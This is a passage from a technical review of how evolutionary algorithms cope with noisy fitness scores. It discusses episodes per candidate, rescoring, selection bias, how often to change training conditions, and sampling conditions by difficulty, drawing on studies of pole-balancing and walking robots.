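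Rescoring can do harm when the scores are merely noisy. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, analysed an algorithm with one parent and one offspring on a standard test problem, where candidates are strings of n bits and the score is the number of ones before the first zero. With some probability, noise flips a bit just before scoring. If the algorithm rescores the parent at every step, it works efficiently only when that probability is at most on the order of (log n)/n², or roughly one evaluation in 2,000 for 100 bits. Antipov and Doerr proved that without rescoring, the algorithm still succeeds when noise affects half of all evaluations, with a bound on its running time only about six times the noise-free one.

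Rescoring hurts here because each new score is another chance for noise to make a good parent look bad, so that a worse offspring replaces it. A parent whose score is too high does little harm, because the error is usually a single bit and a mutation can soon produce a string that truly has that score.

When conditions change, an improvement can't be relied on to displace the parent's 0.75, because that score came from an easy table and there may be no agent that averages 0.75 over the whole range. Antipov and Doerr's proof is therefore a good reason not to rescore parents routinely while the conditions stay the same, but it doesn't justify comparing scores from different tables.

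### How many episodes per candidate

Running more episodes per candidate ranks candidates more accurately but leaves fewer generations. With a budget of B episodes, λ candidates per generation and N episodes per candidate, evolution can run for about B/(λN) generations. The benefit of a larger N falls quickly when candidates are close in quality. If two agents have true averages 0.05 apart and σ = 0.3, and their errors are independent and roughly normal, scoring each on one episode ranks them wrongly 45% of the time. Using 10 episodes each reduces this to 35%, 50 episodes to 20%, and 100 episodes to 12%.

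Pagliuca and Nolfi tested the trade-off on a version of the double-pole problem in which only the starting state varies and the second pole is half as long as the first, which makes balancing harder. Each run had a budget of 32 million episodes. They tried eight values of N from 1 to 1,000, with 40 replications each and new conditions in every generation. In each generation, the agent with the highest fitness also went through 500 separate validation episodes, which counted towards the budget. The table gives the average performance of the best agents evolved with xNES. The other two columns are estimates that assume 19 candidates per generation, the number a common default formula gives for a network with about 150 weights.

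| Episodes per candidate | Generations (estimate) | Share of budget spent on validation (estimate) | Performance, xNES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 96% | 0.087 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 72% | 0.508 |
| 20 | 36,000 | 57% | 0.567 |
| 50 | 22,000 | 34% | 0.605 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 21% | 0.607 |
| 200 | 7,400 | 12% | 0.600 |
| 500 | 3,200 | 5% | 0.558 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 3% | 0.517 |

The results for 50, 100 and 200 episodes do not differ significantly, and Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that about 50 is enough for every algorithm they tried. That is a little too general, since the simplest of their evolution strategies scored 0.213 with 10 episodes and 0.123 with 50. Pagliuca and Nolfi expect the best number of episodes to rise with the total budget.

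Judging by the estimates, validation appears to distort the left side of the table. A run with one episode per candidate uses nearly its whole budget on validation, so it gets only about three times as many generations as a run with 50 episodes, instead of 50 times as many. Its result of 0.087 therefore understates what single episodes can do, but it is so far below 0.508 that a few times more generations would be unlikely to close the gap. On the right, validation uses little of the budget, so the fall from 0.607 to 0.517 fairly measures the harm from using too many episodes.

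In *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, Wang and Lu (2026) strongly favor running more generations over repeating evaluations when scores are noisy. They tested versions of CMA-ES on 30 noisy mathematical functions and six practical tasks, including balancing one pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. Their own method, which rarely repeats an evaluation, beat CMA-ES with ten evaluations per candidate in 86% of the comparisons that had a winner, and CMA-ES with five in 79%. Against plain CMA-ES, which evaluates each candidate once, it won only 54%, and it lost on the standard cart task by 30 runs to 19. Most of the advantage over repeated evaluation evidently came from running more generations.

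Different evaluation budgets probably explain much of the disagreement between Wang and Lu's results and those of Pagliuca and Nolfi. For a function with 40 parameters, Wang and Lu allowed 8,000 evaluations. At 15 candidates per generation, that allows 533 generations with one evaluation per candidate, but only 53 with ten. CMA-ES needs many generations to learn the shape of its distribution, so cutting 533 to 53 severely harms the search, while a run with 22,000 generations can lose some with less harm. Wang and Lu's noise also scatters scores around one true value, without large differences between conditions that favour one candidate over another.

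### When more episodes make the result worse

Carvalho and Nolfi measured how much extra episodes help when the number of simulation steps grows in proportion. They scored each candidate on their five walking robots over 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 episodes, so runs with ten episodes used ten times as many steps as runs with one. They used the wider spread of starting postures, where a single episode gives little information. More episodes significantly helped the hopper, the ant and the humanoid, made no significant difference to the half-cheetah, and made the two-legged walker worse. With 10 replications per setting and only 10 test episodes per agent, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the walker's decline is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

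Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that scoring over many episodes biases evolution towards mediocre but reliable strategies. Averaging can change which agent wins. Suppose a fast robot scores 1.0 from 60% of starting postures but falls over and scores 0.1 from the rest, while a cautious robot always scores 0.7. The fast robot wins 60% of comparisons based on one episode, but only 38% of those based on the average of ten.

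However, the cautious robot has the higher true average, 0.70 against 0.64, and Carvalho and Nolfi measured the average in the final test, so selecting the cautious robot should have raised the walker's test score. The explanation can account for a lower score only if fast, unreliable robots make better ancestors, perhaps because mutations can fix a fast robot's falls more easily than they can speed up a cautious robot. Averaging would then eliminate the fast robots too early.

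With that step added, the explanation is close to the one Carvalho and Nolfi give for why noise on actions helps, which is that errors in selection help a search leave dead ends. Two checks could help show whether caution or the loss of random error is the cause. If it is caution, walkers evolved with ten episodes should be slower, fall less often and have more even scores. If it is the loss of random error, adding random numbers to the ten-episode averages should restore the walker's performance. Carvalho and Nolfi report neither check. Their finding that precise scores can hurt is well supported for this one robot, but their explanation is still a guess.

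### Spending episodes where they matter

An experimenter can also reduce the effect of luck by scoring more candidates once each, so that errors cancel out across similar candidates. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) calls this implicit averaging, and calls scoring the same candidate repeatedly explicit averaging. It gives the example of 1,024 evaluations per generation, which could be used to score 1,024 candidates once each or four candidates 256 times each.

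Adaptive resampling lies between these extremes. Every candidate gets a few episodes, and the algorithm runs more only where the ranking is doubtful. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) distinguishes one-shot schemes, which fix a candidate's number of evaluations when it first appears, from sequential schemes, which recheck the whole population every generation. Its adaptive rules are sequential because such schemes tend to be more efficient. Racing algorithms score candidates one episode at a time and drop each one as soon as there is enough statistical evidence against it.

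Wang and Lu argue that much of this extra effort is wasted. The uncertain cases are the candidates near the cut-off between selected and rejected, and the differences between them shrink as the population converges. Halving a difference quadruples the number of evaluations needed to detect it. Their method instead weights each candidate by its estimated chance of belonging to the selected group, so borderline candidates get intermediate weights. In their main experiments, this took at most one extra evaluation per generation. The method also checks how much the rankings change when it rescores candidates, and returns to plain CMA-ES when the rankings are stable.

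These techniques assume independent measurement errors, and they can undo the benefit of shared conditions. If only some candidates get extra episodes, and the extra conditions happen to be hard, those candidates' averages fall relative to the others for reasons unrelated to their ability. A simple remedy is to keep all the conditions in one ordered list and compare two candidates only on those both have faced.

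### Estimating generalisation from a few episodes

In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) use a large set of conditions but test very few agents on it. Every controller in a population of 200 runs in a single training condition. In each generation, one controller also runs in the whole validation set, which has 180 conditions in the first of their two tasks. Pinville and colleagues choose this controller from those that do well in training and behave most differently from the controllers already tested on the validation set.

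For every other controller, the method estimates the validation score from those of the tested controllers c₁, c₂ and so on:

Ĝ(c) = Σ G(cᵢ) d(cᵢ, c)⁻² / Σ d(cᵢ, c)⁻²,

where G(cᵢ) is the measured score and d is the difference in behaviour. To calculate d, the method turns each controller's sensor and motor signals during the training run into a string of zeros and ones, and counts the positions at which two strings differ. Suppose one tested controller succeeded in 160 of the 180 conditions and another in 40, and a new controller is twice as far from the second as from the first. The weights are then 1 and ¼, and the estimate is (160 + 10)/1.25 = 136. A multi-objective algorithm selects for the training score, this estimate and novelty of behaviour.

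One generation costs 200 + 180 = 380 episodes, against 36,000 for testing everyone on everything. In the first task, a simulated robot sees two signals in turn and must then choose the correct side of a T-shaped maze. Pinville and colleagues compared five methods, each with 20 runs of 3.8 million episodes, and counted a run as successful if its best controller solved at least 150 validation conditions:

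| Conditions used to score each controller | Successful runs out of 20 | Median episodes to success (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed condition | 0 | – |
| All 180 | 1 | 2.59 |
| Ten, fixed for the whole run | 6 | 1.75 |
| Ten, drawn afresh in each generation | 12 | 1.21 |
| One, plus the estimate | 14 | 0.42 |

The medians cover only the successful runs. Fourteen successes against twelve is no real difference, so the estimate's advantage over ten fresh conditions is mainly speed. The estimate assumes that controllers that behave alike in one condition will do about equally well in the others. But two controllers can produce the same run on a level floor and respond quite differently to a slope, and both would get the same estimate.

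### Picking the winner

At the end of a run, the experimenter needs one agent, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest fitness. Suppose a population consists of 100 agents of identical ability, each with a true average of 0.5 and σ = 0.3, and each goes through 20 independently drawn episodes. The typical error of an agent's fitness is 0.3/√20 = 0.067. The largest of 100 independent normal errors is on average 2.5 times the typical one, so the apparent best agent will score about

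0.5 + 2.5 × 0.067 ≈ 0.67,

although it is no better than the other 99. Choosing the highest of many uncertain scores always favours lucky ones, an effect known as selection bias. With 100 episodes each, the apparent best would still score about 0.575.

If the agents are all tested under the same conditions, luck separates their scores less. With a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, the best of a generation would on average look only about 0.05 better than the others. But easy or hard conditions now raise or lower the scores of the whole generation together, so scores from different generations are no longer comparable. Over 1,000 generations of such agents, with new conditions each time, the highest fitness would be about 0.76, and it would come from a generation that drew easy conditions.

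In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) encountered selection bias while evolving pipelines of small language models that write and repair code. Every pipeline in a generation faced the same 25 programming problems, and the set rotated between generations. Fitness from a single evaluation was 5 to 7% too high, so McAndrews reported scores from five new runs on all 164 problems of the benchmark. The new runs remove the luck of a single run, but they do not show how the winner would do on unfamiliar problems, because the 164 include the ones used for selection.

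Pagliuca and Nolfi's remedy is to rescore the fittest agent of each generation on separate validation conditions, which stay the same throughout the run. The agent that performs best on them wins. Rescoring only the last generation takes less computation, but Pagliuca and Nolfi found that rescoring every generation was more effective. Most of their winners came from the final phases of a run, but a substantial minority came from the middle, and some from the beginning.

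An agent from the middle of a run can be the best because later generations adapt to the conditions they happen to draw and may lose some general ability. It can also score highest without any later decline. If true performance stops improving halfway through, all later generations are equally good, and small errors in the validation scores determine which one scores highest. An early winner is therefore weak evidence that evolution later went wrong. In either case, saving the best agent of every generation takes almost no resources and lets the experimenter go back to the winner.

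### A third set for the reported score

The winner's validation score is the highest of many, so it is also biased upwards, though much less. With σ = 0.3 and 500 episodes, the typical error is 0.013. If 1,000 equally good agents had independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 0.04 too high. The real bias is smaller, because successive generations resemble one another and face the same validation conditions. To avoid this bias, the experimenter tests the winner on conditions that have played no part in any choice and reports that score. Pinville and colleagues took this division into training, validation and test sets from supervised machine learning. The test score is unbiased only if nobody uses the test set to choose anything. If an experimenter compares several values of N on the test set and reports the best result, the test set has become a second validation set.

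Pagliuca and Nolfi report the same validation scores they used to pick the winners, so their figures are probably slightly too high. The bias is larger for runs with more generations, which have more chances of a lucky score, but it could account for less than 0.02 of the 0.088 difference measured between 50 and 1,000 episodes per candidate.

In Pinville and colleagues' second task, a robot had to find balls in an arena and carry them to a basket. Controllers were scored in four conditions, newly drawn each generation from the 30 validation conditions. They collected a median of 2.13 balls in the validation set but only 0.74 in the test set. Selection bias explains only part of this drop, because the test also measured performance outside the range of conditions used in evolution. Its arena was larger, and the robots started from new positions and angles. For controllers evolved with the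 estimate of generalisation, the score fell only from 2.63 to 2.23, and this difference was not statistically significant.

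## Changing the conditions from generation to generation

A population can adapt to a table of conditions that stays the same, so the experimenter must decide how long to keep each table. If the table changes every generation, selection favours slightly different agents each time. Milano and colleagues compared three regimes on the double-pole problem with a sloping floor and friction. The fixed regime uses one random table for the whole run, the always-changing regime uses a new table every generation, and the periodic regime changes the table after a set number of generations, usually 100.

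### Three regimes compared

Every run had a population of 100 and a budget of 50 million episodes. Within each regime, Milano and colleagues varied the number of episodes per agent, the mutation rate and the amount of random noise they added to fitness before ranking. They ran 10 replications of each combination and tested the evolved agents on the same 1,000 random conditions. The table shows the best result for each regime, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The middle columns are estimated from the budget.

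| Regime | Episodes per agent | Generations (estimate) | Different conditions in the whole run (estimate) | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 200 | 2,500 | 200 | 659 |
| Always changing | 25 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 710 |
| Periodic, every 100 generations | 25 | 19,800 | 5,000 | 760 |

The differences between the regimes are statistically significant, and the periodic regime still led with double the budget, at 100 million episodes. Each score is the best of 75 to 90 combinations, so all three are probably a little too high. This bias does not explain the periodic regime's lead, because it favors the fixed regime, which had the most combinations to choose from.

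Agents in the fixed regime need many episodes because their one table is the only sample of the range they meet. The best score in this regime rose from 646 with 50 episodes to 658 with 100 and 659 with 200, then fell to 626 with 300, which left time for only about 1,700 generations.

Whether constantly changing the table helps depends on the table's size. With 50 episodes per agent, the always-changing regime scored 699 and the fixed one 646. With 200 episodes, the always-changing regime scored lower, 617 against 659, probably because a table of 200 conditions already represents the range fairly well and constant change uses up generations. The periodic regime beat both at both sizes. With a single episode per agent, the best score was only 130 with constant change and 95 with a fixed table, so new conditions in later generations did not make up for having too few in each.

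Milano and colleagues also varied the number of generations between new tables, using 50 episodes per agent and 10 replications. Intervals of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 generations gave similar results, all better than changing the table every generation, every 500 generations or more, or never. A test for differences among the five good intervals gave p = 0.09, so one may be somewhat better than the others, but experimenters evidently do not need to choose the interval precisely.

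Fitness can be misleading when conditions never change. In an earlier comparison, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2018, *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*) evolved networks on three versions of the double-pole problem, using either eight fixed starts or eight random ones. On the hardest version, networks evolved with xNES from the fixed starts reached a fitness of 0.842 but scored only 0.220 when tested from 1,000 random starts. Networks evolved from random starts reached a lower fitness, 0.502, but scored 0.520 on the test. Random starts gave the better test score for all three algorithms on all three versions. However, each of the eight fixed starts set one variable to an extreme value and the others to zero. Fixed starts drawn at random from the whole range would have represented the test better, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm of keeping conditions fixed.

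### The cost of rescoring parents

The periodic regime's advantage could come partly from its larger number of generations. Parents need new scores only when the table changes, so a generation takes 100 × 25 = 2,500 episodes with an old table and 5,000 with a new one. With a new table every generation, 50 million episodes are enough for 10,000 generations. With a new table every 100 generations, rescoring the parents adds only 1% more episodes, so 50 million are enough for about 19,800 generations.

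Milano and colleagues answered this objection by comparing the regimes after 5,000 generations each, and the periodic regime still did better. This is a demanding test because, with the same number of episodes per agent, the always-changing regime uses almost twice as many episodes to reach 5,000 generations. Rescoring may account for some of the gap between 710 and 760, but not all of it.

### Variation and stability

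Milano and colleagues explain the result as a balance between variation and stability. A new table changes which agents do well, so mutations that alter behaviour can spread where selection would have removed them under the old table. Some of these mutations are also useful in other conditions. But evolution needs time to build on them through further mutations, and if the table changes again in the next generation, selection may remove them first. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Environmental Variations Promotes Adaptation in Artificial Evolution* (2017), gives the same two requirements.

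To test this, they measured how fast agents changed over 5,000 generations. Every 100 generations, they ran the best agent and its ancestor from 100 generations earlier through 729 systematically chosen conditions, and counted those in which one balanced the poles and the other failed. They also counted the weights and biases that differed from those of an ancestor 500 generations earlier. By both measures, agents in the periodic regime changed more than those in the other two. Agents that changed faster also tended to perform better, with rank correlations of 0.52 for behaviour and 0.53 for weights.

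These correlations only weakly support the explanation. A correlation of 0.52 needs about 90 agents to reach the reported p-value of less than 10⁻⁷, and each regime had only 30 replications, so the analysis probably pooled all three regimes. If so, the correlation could appear because the periodic regime caused both faster change and better performance, without one causing the other. The behavioural measure also counts every condition that an agent learns to handle as a change, so agents that improve more necessarily change more. The count of altered weights avoids this problem, but it includes mutations that have no effect on behaviour.

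Faster genetic change alone does not explain the benefit of varying conditions. Raising the mutation rate from 1% to 2% lowered the best score from 760 to 714 in the periodic regime and from 710 to 682 in the always-changing one, and made almost no difference in the fixed one. Extra randomness in selection does not explain the benefit either. In the fixed regime, the best score was 658 without added noise and 659 with it, although noise did help at some settings. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Across Generations Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, the journal version of the study, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2019) attribute the advantage "at least in part" to retained behavioural changes.

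They did rule out one alternative explanation, that certain tables are unusually good at guiding evolution and a run that keeps changing tables eventually reaches one of them. They took populations that had evolved in the periodic regime for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 generations, made 100 copies of each, and evolved every copy for 500 generations with a different table. At the two earlier stages, all the tables improved performance by similar amounts. After 10,000 generations, the effects were about ten times smaller, and more tables raised performance than lowered it. None of the tables gave evolution a special boost. One hundred tables is a reasonable sample because a run in the periodic regime, at 50 episodes per agent, uses only about that many. A table too rare to appear among them would be missing from most runs, so it could not explain a consistent advantage.

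### Five algorithms

Moderate change is not the best choice for every algorithm. Pagliuca and Nolfi compared five on the version of the problem with a longer second pole, where only the starting state varies. Each candidate ran 20 episodes, the total budget was 32 million, and each figure is an average of 40 replications:

| New table of conditions | SSS | CMA-ES | xNES | sNES | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
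| Never | 0.043 | 0.364 | 0.521 | 0.325 | 0.174 |
| Every 100 generations | 0.269 | 0.510 | 0.536 | 0.376 | 0.191 |
| Every 50 generations | 0.313 | 0.549 | 0.554 | 0.388 | **0.194** |
| Every 25 generations | 0.332 | **0.571** | 0.555 | 0.384 | 0.174 |
| Every 10 generations | **0.335** | 0.570 | 0.552 | 0.442 | 0.165 |
| Every generation | 0.151 | 0.455 | **0.567** | **0.483** | 0.166 |

SSS (stochastic steady state) is a simple strategy in which parents compete with their offspring, much like the algorithm in Milano and colleagues' study. sNES is a simplified version of xNES that ignores how the effects of different weights depend on one another. SSS and CMA-ES did best with a new table every 10 to 50 generations. sNES did best with a new table every generation. xNES did too, but its scores at intervals of 10 to 50 generations were not significantly lower. The interval made almost no difference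 for NEAT.

The CMA-ES results are stronger evidence for moderate change than the double-pole study with surviving parents. CMA-ES has no parents to rescore, so its runs have the same number of generations whatever the interval, yet its performance fell from 0.571 to 0.455 when the table changed every generation. Rescoring cannot be the main reason for SSS's drop in performance either. If SSS had a population of 20, as in Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi's study, changing the table every generation would have given it just over a quarter fewer generations than changing it every 10, but its performance fell by more than half.

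Pagliuca and Nolfi varied the interval only with 20 episodes per candidate, and the number of episodes only with a new table every generation. xNES reached its highest score, 0.607, with 100 episodes and a new table every generation, but it is unknown how it would have done with 100 episodes and a table that lasted for 10 generations. For CMA-ES, changing the interval helped more than adding episodes. It scored only 0.504 even with 200 episodes per candidate when the table changed every generation.

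Pagliuca and Nolfi tested all five algorithms on two further problems, changing the table every 20 generations because intervals of about that length had worked well on average. In the car race, CMA-ES and xNES did significantly better than the other three. In the second problem, ten simulated robots with identical controllers collected food in an arena 5 m square and carried it to a nest. Each robot's energy ran out after ten seconds away from the nest, and the positions of the nest and robots varied between episodes. Many of the evolved groups formed a moving chain, with one end anchored at the nest and the other sweeping slowly across the arena. CMA-ES, xNES and sNES did equally well on this task, and better than SSS and NEAT. The 20-generation interval probably put sNES at a disadvantage, since on the pole problem it had scored well below its best at intervals of 10 to 50 generations.

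The size of SSS's disadvantage is less certain than the table suggests. A year earlier, Pagliuca and colleagues tested it on nearly the same long-pole problem, with random starts throughout, and it scored 0.431 against 0.520 for xNES. The gap was much wider in the later study, where the scores were 0.151 and 0.567. For the earlier study, they tried seven mutation rates and eight levels of added noise to find the best setting for SSS. Differences in tuning, in the number of episodes or in the simulation could explain much of its lower score in the later study. NEAT ran with its inventors' recommended settings, which may not suit this problem.

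### Averaging over time

Pagliuca and Nolfi give two reasons why algorithms that adjust a probability distribution may suit changing conditions. First, these algorithms average gradually over many generations, which may also explain how walking robots evolved even though their rankings were mostly luck. Second, they favour regions of the search space where slightly different networks all do well, and networks that tolerate changes in their weights may also tend to tolerate changes in their surroundings. Pagliuca and Nolfi leave it to future research to establish how much each effect contributes.

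A simple model shows how averaging over time works. Let m be the centre of the distribution, and suppose that each generation moves it by a small step,

m_new = m + η(G + b),

where η sets the size of the step, G is the direction that improves the average score over the whole range, and b is the error that arises because the current table is only a sample. Over T generations, the useful parts of the steps add up to ηTG. If the table never changes, the errors point the same way every time and add up to ηTb, so the ratio of error to useful movement never improves. If the table changes every generation, the errors point in random directions and partly cancel, and their sum is typically only about η√T b. With a new table every K generations, it is about η√(TK) b.

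Over 10,000 generations, the errors would then add up to 10,000 units with a fixed table, 1,000 with a new one every 100 generations, and 100 with a new one every generation, while the useful movement is the same in all three cases. The model treats G and b as constant in size, which they are not, but it shows why a few episodes per generation can be enough. It also explains why smaller steps help, since they spread the same movement over more tables. This fits earlier results from Pagliuca and colleagues, who tested xNES on three versions of a problem. With fixed starts, the best learning rate (which sets the step size) was 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the version, but with random starts it was 0.1 in all three. They tried no rate below 0.1, so a lower one might have done better.

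The model predicts that changing the table every generation is always best. This matches the results for sNES and broadly those for xNES, but not those for CMA-ES. Pagliuca and Nolfi note that changing conditions may also make the estimated direction less accurate, but they do not explain why this would affect CMA-ES more. The reason may be how CMA-ES controls its step length. It takes longer steps when successive moves point the same way and shorter ones when they cancel out. Moves would cancel more often when the table changes every generation than when it lasts for 10 or 25, so CMA-ES may shorten its steps too early and stop making progress. An experimenter could check this by recording the step length in both regimes, or by repeating the runs with a fixed schedule of step lengths.

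### Compounding across generations

In algorithms that keep a population, an agent must leave descendants generation after generation, whatever the conditions. Population genetics offers a useful way to analyze this. Suppose that conditions alternate between two kinds, and that one lineage doubles under the first kind and shrinks to 0.4 of its size under the second. Because growth multiplies, one generation of each kind leaves the lineage at 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 times its original size, even though the average of 2.0 and 0.4 is 1.2. After 20 generations, it is down to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its original size. Another lineage that multiplies by 1.0 under both kinds has a lower average but keeps its size, and so takes over.

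The outcome depends on whether conditions vary within a generation or between generations. If half of the first lineage met each kind of condition in every generation, the lineage would grow by 20% each time, because the two halves add together. It shrinks only when all its members meet bad conditions at the same time, which happens when every candidate faces the same table. Changing the table between generations can therefore select for steady agents, even if fitness within each generation is a plain average. Pagliuca and Nolfi use a similar argument to explain why a few episodes per agent can be enough. A fragile agent may win under one table, but its offspring are unlikely to survive the next ones.

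The numbers do not carry over directly to most evolutionary algorithms, which select by rank. In Milano and colleagues' algorithm, a parent leaves two individuals (itself and one offspring), one or none, and how far its score is above or below the cut-off for survival makes no difference. An agent that misses the cut-off disappears, however good its record, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the whole product zero.

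Rank selection can therefore remove good agents when the table changes very often. Suppose an excellent agent has a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off on any new table because the table contains conditions it handles badly. Over ten generations with a new table each time, its chance of surviving is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If one table lasts for all ten generations, its chance is 90%. The agent's offspring may preserve most of its abilities, but they are likely to fail on the same tables. This could explain why SSS did much worse with constant change than with a new table every ten generations, although nobody appears to have tested it.

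Compounding matters even less for CMA-ES, xNES and sNES. Their candidates do not survive from one generation to the next, so there are no lineages to grow or shrink. The effects of successive tables on the search distribution are mostly additive, as in the model of averaging over time.

### Why a few changing conditions can be enough

Agents in the always-changing regime may meet 25 conditions in each generation. It is not obvious why they do not evolve to handle just those 25, then the next 25, and so on. Baxter raised this question in a 1992 paper that was not posted as a preprint until 2025. He tested his logic-learning networks under two to six random settings per generation, and five was the smallest number that consistently produced networks with a general ability to learn.

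Baxter gives two reasons why these networks did not adapt to only five settings. First, each generation faces different settings, so adapting to the current ones does little for a network's offspring, while genetic material that helps in many settings keeps its advantage. Second, a general solution may be no harder to find than a narrow one. Learning correctly in five settings was about as hard for these networks as learning correctly in all of them, so a network that managed the five would probably manage the rest. In four of five evolutionary runs, the best network eventually learned perfectly in every possible setting. The quickest run took 35 generations and, at five settings per generation, used at most 175 of the 480 possible combinations of order and training length, not counting the networks' random initial states.

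The argument about inheritance applies to any task, but the one about difficulty depends on the task. A rule that learns simple functions either works or fails, and one that works in five settings almost has to be general. Pole balancing allows degrees of success. Even the best agents in Milano and colleagues' study averaged 760 out of 1,000, and an agent can do well on gentle slopes without doing well on steep ones. A small table therefore constrains an agent less, so robustness depends more on new tables.

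Milano and Nolfi (2018), in *Evolving Robust Solutions for Stochastically Varying Problems*, found that a few conditions that changed at a moderate rate gave better results than a larger number of conditions. The agents evolved convergent strategies, which are ways of acting that made the control problem simpler. On the double-pole cart, for example, an agent might bring the cart and poles into much the same state from many starts and then balance them from there. It then needs many ways of reaching that state but only one way of balancing, and practice from a few starts helps with others.

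Changing the conditions between generations cannot produce a robust agent if no single agent can do well in all of them. Kaneko (2013), in *Evolution of Robustness and Plasticity under Environmental Fluctuation*, evolved simulated gene networks in which eight target genes had to be switched on. In one experiment, the target alternated every ten generations between all eight genes on and four on with four off. The networks received no signal showing which target applied, so no network could reliably satisfy both. Fitness dropped at each switch and recovered as the population evolved again. Average fitness over time was highest with a moderate amount of random noise in how the genes behaved. With less noise, robustness to mutation did not evolve, and with more, the population adapted too slowly to each switch. Changing the target therefore selected for populations that could re-adapt quickly,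 rather than for networks that did well on both targets. An experimenter who varies something that the agent can neither sense nor infer may get the same result, unless one behaviour works for all its values.

The effect of change may also depend on its pattern. AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025) describes a study in which University of Vermont researchers evolved simulated organisms in 105 changing environments, such as cycles of heat and cold or of drought and rain. It reports that the fluctuations helped in some cases and did harm in others. The study concerned how populations evolve, not how well a finished agent copes with new conditions, so it gives no direct guidance on how often to change a table. It does suggest caution about generalising from one or two problems, and most of the direct evidence on intervals comes from versions of the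 double-pole task.

### Choosing an interval

An interval of 10 to 50 generations is a reasonable starting point for CMA-ES and for algorithms with surviving parents, since it falls within the best range in both double-pole studies. For xNES and sNES, changing the table every generation is the better first choice. The interval should also be short compared with the run. An interval of 100 generations provides 200 tables in a run of 20,000 generations but only five in a run of 500, and in the shorter run the final agents may be fitted mainly to the last table. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Embodied Agents* describes a way to choose new conditions by their estimated difficulty instead of at random.

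When parents survive, the experimenter can check the interval without extra evaluations by comparing the survivors' average score on the old table with their rescored average on the new one. A single drop may only mean that the new table is harder, but these differences in difficulty should cancel out over many changes. If scores still fall by a large amount on average, the agents are overfitting to each table, or selection is favouring those that were lucky on it. If the drop is large at an interval of 100 generations and much smaller at 10, the shorter interval is probably worth the extra rescoring. Testing the finished agents on separate conditions then shows whether it helped.

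## Ordering the conditions and evolving against opponents

The methods described so far draw new conditions at random. A random draw usually includes conditions that nearly every agent already handles, and these do little to separate good agents from bad ones. An experimenter can instead pick conditions to suit the current population, change them on a planned schedule, or let a second search process create them.

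### Drawing conditions by difficulty

The method in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Embodied Agents* picks conditions according to how badly recent agents did in them. It can be added to any evolutionary algorithm, and Milano and Nolfi tested it with OpenAI-ES and 40 candidates per generation. If each candidate runs η episodes, the method works as follows:

1. During the first tenth of the run, draw conditions at random and record the scores.
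2. From then on, take the average of the last five scores in each condition, ρ, and rescale it so that the hardest condition gets 0 and the easiest gets 1: ρ̂ = (ρ − ρ_min) / (ρ_max − ρ_min).
3. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into η bands. Band number e runs from g((e − 1)/η) to g(e/η), where g is called the difficulty function.
4. Draw one condition at random from each band. If a band is empty, use one of the two nearest bands that are not.

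With g(x) = x, all the bands have the same width. With a power function such as g(x) = x³, the bands at the hard end are narrow and those at the easy end are wide. Since every band supplies one episode whatever its width, more of the episodes then come from hard conditions. For five episodes, the bands look like this:

| Difficulty function | Limits of the five bands | Average rescaled score of the conditions drawn |
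|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.50 |
| x² | 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64, 1 | 0.34 |
| x³ | 0, 0.008, 0.064, 0.216, 0.512, 1 | 0.26 |
| x⁴ | 0, 0.002, 0.026, 0.130, 0.410, 1 | 0.21 |

The last column assumes that no band is empty and that scores are spread evenly within each one. With the cubic function, four of the five episodes use conditions from about the lower half of the scale.

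Difficulty here is relative to the current population, so a condition stops counting as hard once agents have learned to handle it. Recorded scores can be out of date. A condition that no agent has met for a long time keeps the scores of weaker ancestors, so it looks harder than it is, but the method soon draws it again and corrects the error. The opposite error lasts longer, because when the population loses an ability, the conditions that need it still look easy, and a power function rarely draws easy conditions.

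### Equal difficulty and harder conditions

Milano and Nolfi compared random draws with the linear function and three power functions on two tasks, with 10 replications each. The first was the double-pole problem with a longer second pole, in which six starting values vary. Each run lasted a billion simulation steps, and the test used 1,000 random starts. In the second task, a simulated two-legged walker had to cross a row of five obstacles, each a small stump, a large stump, stairs up, stairs down or a hole. That allows 5⁵ = 3,125 courses, although the paper gives 3,625. These runs lasted 300 million steps, and the test used 500 random courses.

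On both tasks, the linear function did better than random draws (p = 0.008 for the poles and 0.007 for the walker), and all three power functions did better than the linear one. The cubic function did best on the poles, while the three power functions did not differ significantly on the walker. The improvement did not make the agents worse in easy conditions. Milano and Nolfi tested the pole-balancing agents from 729 systematically chosen starts, and the cubic function equalled or beat random draws in the large majority.

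They attribute the linear function's gain to testing every candidate under similarly difficult conditions. With random draws, one candidate may get mostly easy conditions and another mostly hard ones, which makes their scores harder to compare. Taking one condition from each band gives every candidate a similar mix. They attribute the further gain from the power functions to more practice in hard conditions.

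The claim that the power functions help by giving agents harder conditions is well supported, because they differ from the linear function only in where the bands lie. It is less certain that the linear function's gain comes from equal difficulty, because its bands have equal widths on the scale of scores but don't contain equal numbers of conditions. If 80% of conditions had a rescaled score above 0.5, about eight of ten random draws would come from this easier half of the scale, whereas the linear function would take only five from it. The linear function would then already be giving agents harder conditions than random sampling does, which could explain part of its gain. Bands that each contain the same number of conditions would isolate the effect of equal difficulty.

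Pagliuca and Nolfi equalise difficulty more simply, by giving every candidate the same conditions. In Milano and Nolfi's comparison, each candidate drew its own conditions, so the results don't show whether the linear function would beat a shared table of conditions. An experimenter could combine the two methods by using a power function to draw one table for the whole generation.

### Too many conditions, and impossible ones

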